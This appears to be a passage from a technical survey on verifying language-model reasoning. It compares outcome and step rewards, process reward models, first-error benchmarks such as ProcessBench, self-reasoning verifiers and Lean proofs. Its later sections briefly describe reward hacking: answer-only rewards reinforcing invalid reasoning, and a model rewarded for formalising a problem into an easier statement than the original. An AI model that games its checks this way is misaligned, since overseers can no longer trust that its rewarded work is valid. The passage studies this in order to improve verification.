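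In a list of permutation products, what comes next depends only on the latest product and the remaining shuffles. For a given list of shuffles, there are therefore at most 120 states at each step, however many ways there are to reach them. Arguments in ordinary language can rarely be summarized so compactly.

Even with few steps, outcomes can be much less informative than step rewards. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that collect their own data. They show that outcomes are again almost as good as step rewards if a similar coverage coefficient is small. But they also construct a family of two-step problems with d unknown parameters in which coverage does not help. In these problems, a learner that sees step rewards needs only about d²/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy, while the number of runs grows exponentially with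 d if the learner sees only the total reward.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a more moderate gap for verifiers. If no step in a chain of n steps is redundant, outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor that grows like n/ln n. The paper reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for chains of 20 steps, which matches 20/ln 20. The match is suspiciously close, since the theorem determines the ratio only up to a constant factor. An n/ln n gap would be compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, which allows any polynomial factor.

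### Amount of data and depth of computation

Jia and colleagues' theorem counts the examples a learner needs, assuming that someone has already worked out the total reward for every recorded run. It is therefore compatible with the finding that a bare answer can be as hard to check as to compute, which concerns the computation needed to check a new case.

A learner could, for example, discover the table of 14,400 products of two permutations from final answers alone, by studying lists of length two. A shallow verifier needs only this table to check a long trace, but unless TC0 = NC1, no number of examples would let it check the final product without the trace at every length. The theorem also doesn't account for the learner's computing time, and finding step rewards that fit all the totals may be computationally hard.

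Unlabelled steps also help a learner. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a learner that has to imitate a generator. If the learner sees the full traces and the set of possible next-token rules has finite VC dimension, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the length of the traces.

### Estimating step labels from outcomes

Developers can turn answer labels into step labels by having the generator complete an unfinished solution many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a step by the chance of success after it can favour the wrong policy, whereas rewarding it by its advantage, the amount by which the step changes that chance, does not.

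Suppose a generator can solve a problem with method X or method Y, and picks each half the time. After X, it succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever it does next. After Y, it picks with equal probability between a continuation that always works and one that never does. Overall, it succeeds with probability 0.65. The table compares the two methods, each with its best continuation.

| Method | Sum of the chances of success | Sum of the advantages | True chance of success |
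|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 1 |

Adding up the chances of success ranks X above Y, although Y is better. The advantages rank the methods correctly because they always add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, here 0.65.

However, such a label measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. A wrong step gets a good label if the generator usually corrects the mistake later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to remove such labels. A language model reads the step together with a continuation that reached the right answer, and marks the step as incorrect if the continuation corrected it.

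### Tests of finding the first wrong step

The benchmark ProcessBench tests the ability to find a mistake in a solution, which is a different skill from choosing a solution with the right answer. According to *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), open-weight models wrote solutions to problems from four collections, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad mathematics. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none.

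The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which the verifier flags nothing and the share of faulty solutions in which its first flag is on the right step, so it is low if either share is low. A verifier with 90 per cent on correct solutions and 50 per cent on faulty ones scores 64 per cent, and one that accepts everything scores zero. The test is stricter than soundness in one respect, because a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a faulty solution if its first flag is on the wrong step.

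Step labels still seem to matter for this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method was 9.2 per cent ahead of an ordinary PRM trained on step labels on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, scored best overall, while a PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" scored very low. A verifier good enough to select answers may therefore be poor at explaining what is wrong with the answers it rejects.

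*GPRM* (2026) uses two newer benchmarks that extend the task. PRMBench tests whether a model can find all the wrong steps in a solution as well as the first. Agent Error Bench tests whether it can find the earliest critical error in records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as online shopping. In one version, the model must also identify the part of the agent that caused the error.

*LSR-Ben* (2026) covers the natural sciences, computer science and logic. It notes that a step that builds on an earlier mistake is hard to classify. In the faulty list of permutation products, for example, the fourth line follows correctly from the third, but the product it gives is wrong. Asking only for the first error avoids having to classify such steps.

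*AudioProcessBench* (2026) contains 3,872 traces in which models reason about sound recordings. About 41 per cent of the 23,497 steps are wrong, and the first error is most often in step 2 or 3, soon after the model describes the recording. A verifier that applies only the rules of inference would miss many of these errors, because finding them requires comparing the text with the recording.

### Verifiers that write their own reasoning

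A process reward model (PRM) that scores every step in one forward pass stays within TC0. So if a single step gives the value of a Boolean formula, the PRM cannot check that step for formulas of every length unless TC0 = NC1.

A verifier that writes its own trace before giving a verdict can evaluate the formula one operation at a time. With polynomially many tokens, it can in principle check any step that some polynomial-time algorithm can check. It can also start from a model that already reasons well, so it may need far fewer step labels than a one-pass PRM. However, it is slower. If a solution has 50 steps and the verifier writes 500 tokens about each, it must generate 25,000 tokens, whereas a one-pass PRM needs only one forward pass. The verifier can check the 50 steps in parallel, but it must still generate the 500 tokens for each check in sequence.

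Such a verifier may not need any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the verifier only for predicting the outcome correctly. The paper proves that the verifier's written thoughts must contain information about whether the steps are correct if the outcome is hard to predict from the input alone, the verifier predicts it well, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct.

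The proof measures difficulty by entropy, which ignores computing time. A mathematics problem and a complete solution determine whether the answer is right, so a reader with unlimited time has no uncertainty, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The argument is more plausible if "hard to predict" means hard for the model to predict in one pass, but the entropy bound does not prove that version.

The verifier's own reasoning may also be wrong. A correct verdict is weak evidence that the reasoning is right, because a guess between "correct" and "faulty" succeeds half the time. Asking for the first wrong step makes guessing harder, since a ten-step solution allows eleven answers, including "none". A second verifier could check the first one's reasoning, but then the second one's reasoning would need checking too. The series of checks has to end in something simple to confirm, such as a table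 lookup or a calculation by an ordinary program.

### Checkable answers and formal proofs

Some developers skip the learned verifier and reward the generator directly when a program confirms its answer. DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way, and Jia and colleagues cite the result as a sign that step labels may be less important than researchers had thought. This works best when the answer is hard to guess or is its own witness, like a satisfying assignment. Otherwise, the reward may reinforce bad reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues used this method on the generator that had imitated written solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3 to 20.2 per cent under majority voting. Wrong reasoning behind right answers went from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change.

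Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this problem. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. A proof passes only if all its steps are valid, so a model rewarded for accepted proofs is never rewarded for reaching a right result through invalid reasoning. The distinction between outcome and step labels largely disappears, although the model still has to learn which valid steps are useful. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with rewards from Lean. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into Lean.

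The guarantee doesn't cover the translation of a problem into Lean. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Someone who writes an ordinary identity with natural numbers may therefore state a different theorem from the one they intended. If a model translates the problems itself, it may be rewarded for proving an easier statement than the original.

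Most reasoning by language models has no formal version, so checking it still depends on learned verifiers. Balcan and colleagues report that such verifiers contributed to a gold-level result at the 2025 Olympiad, and mention uses in law and medicine.
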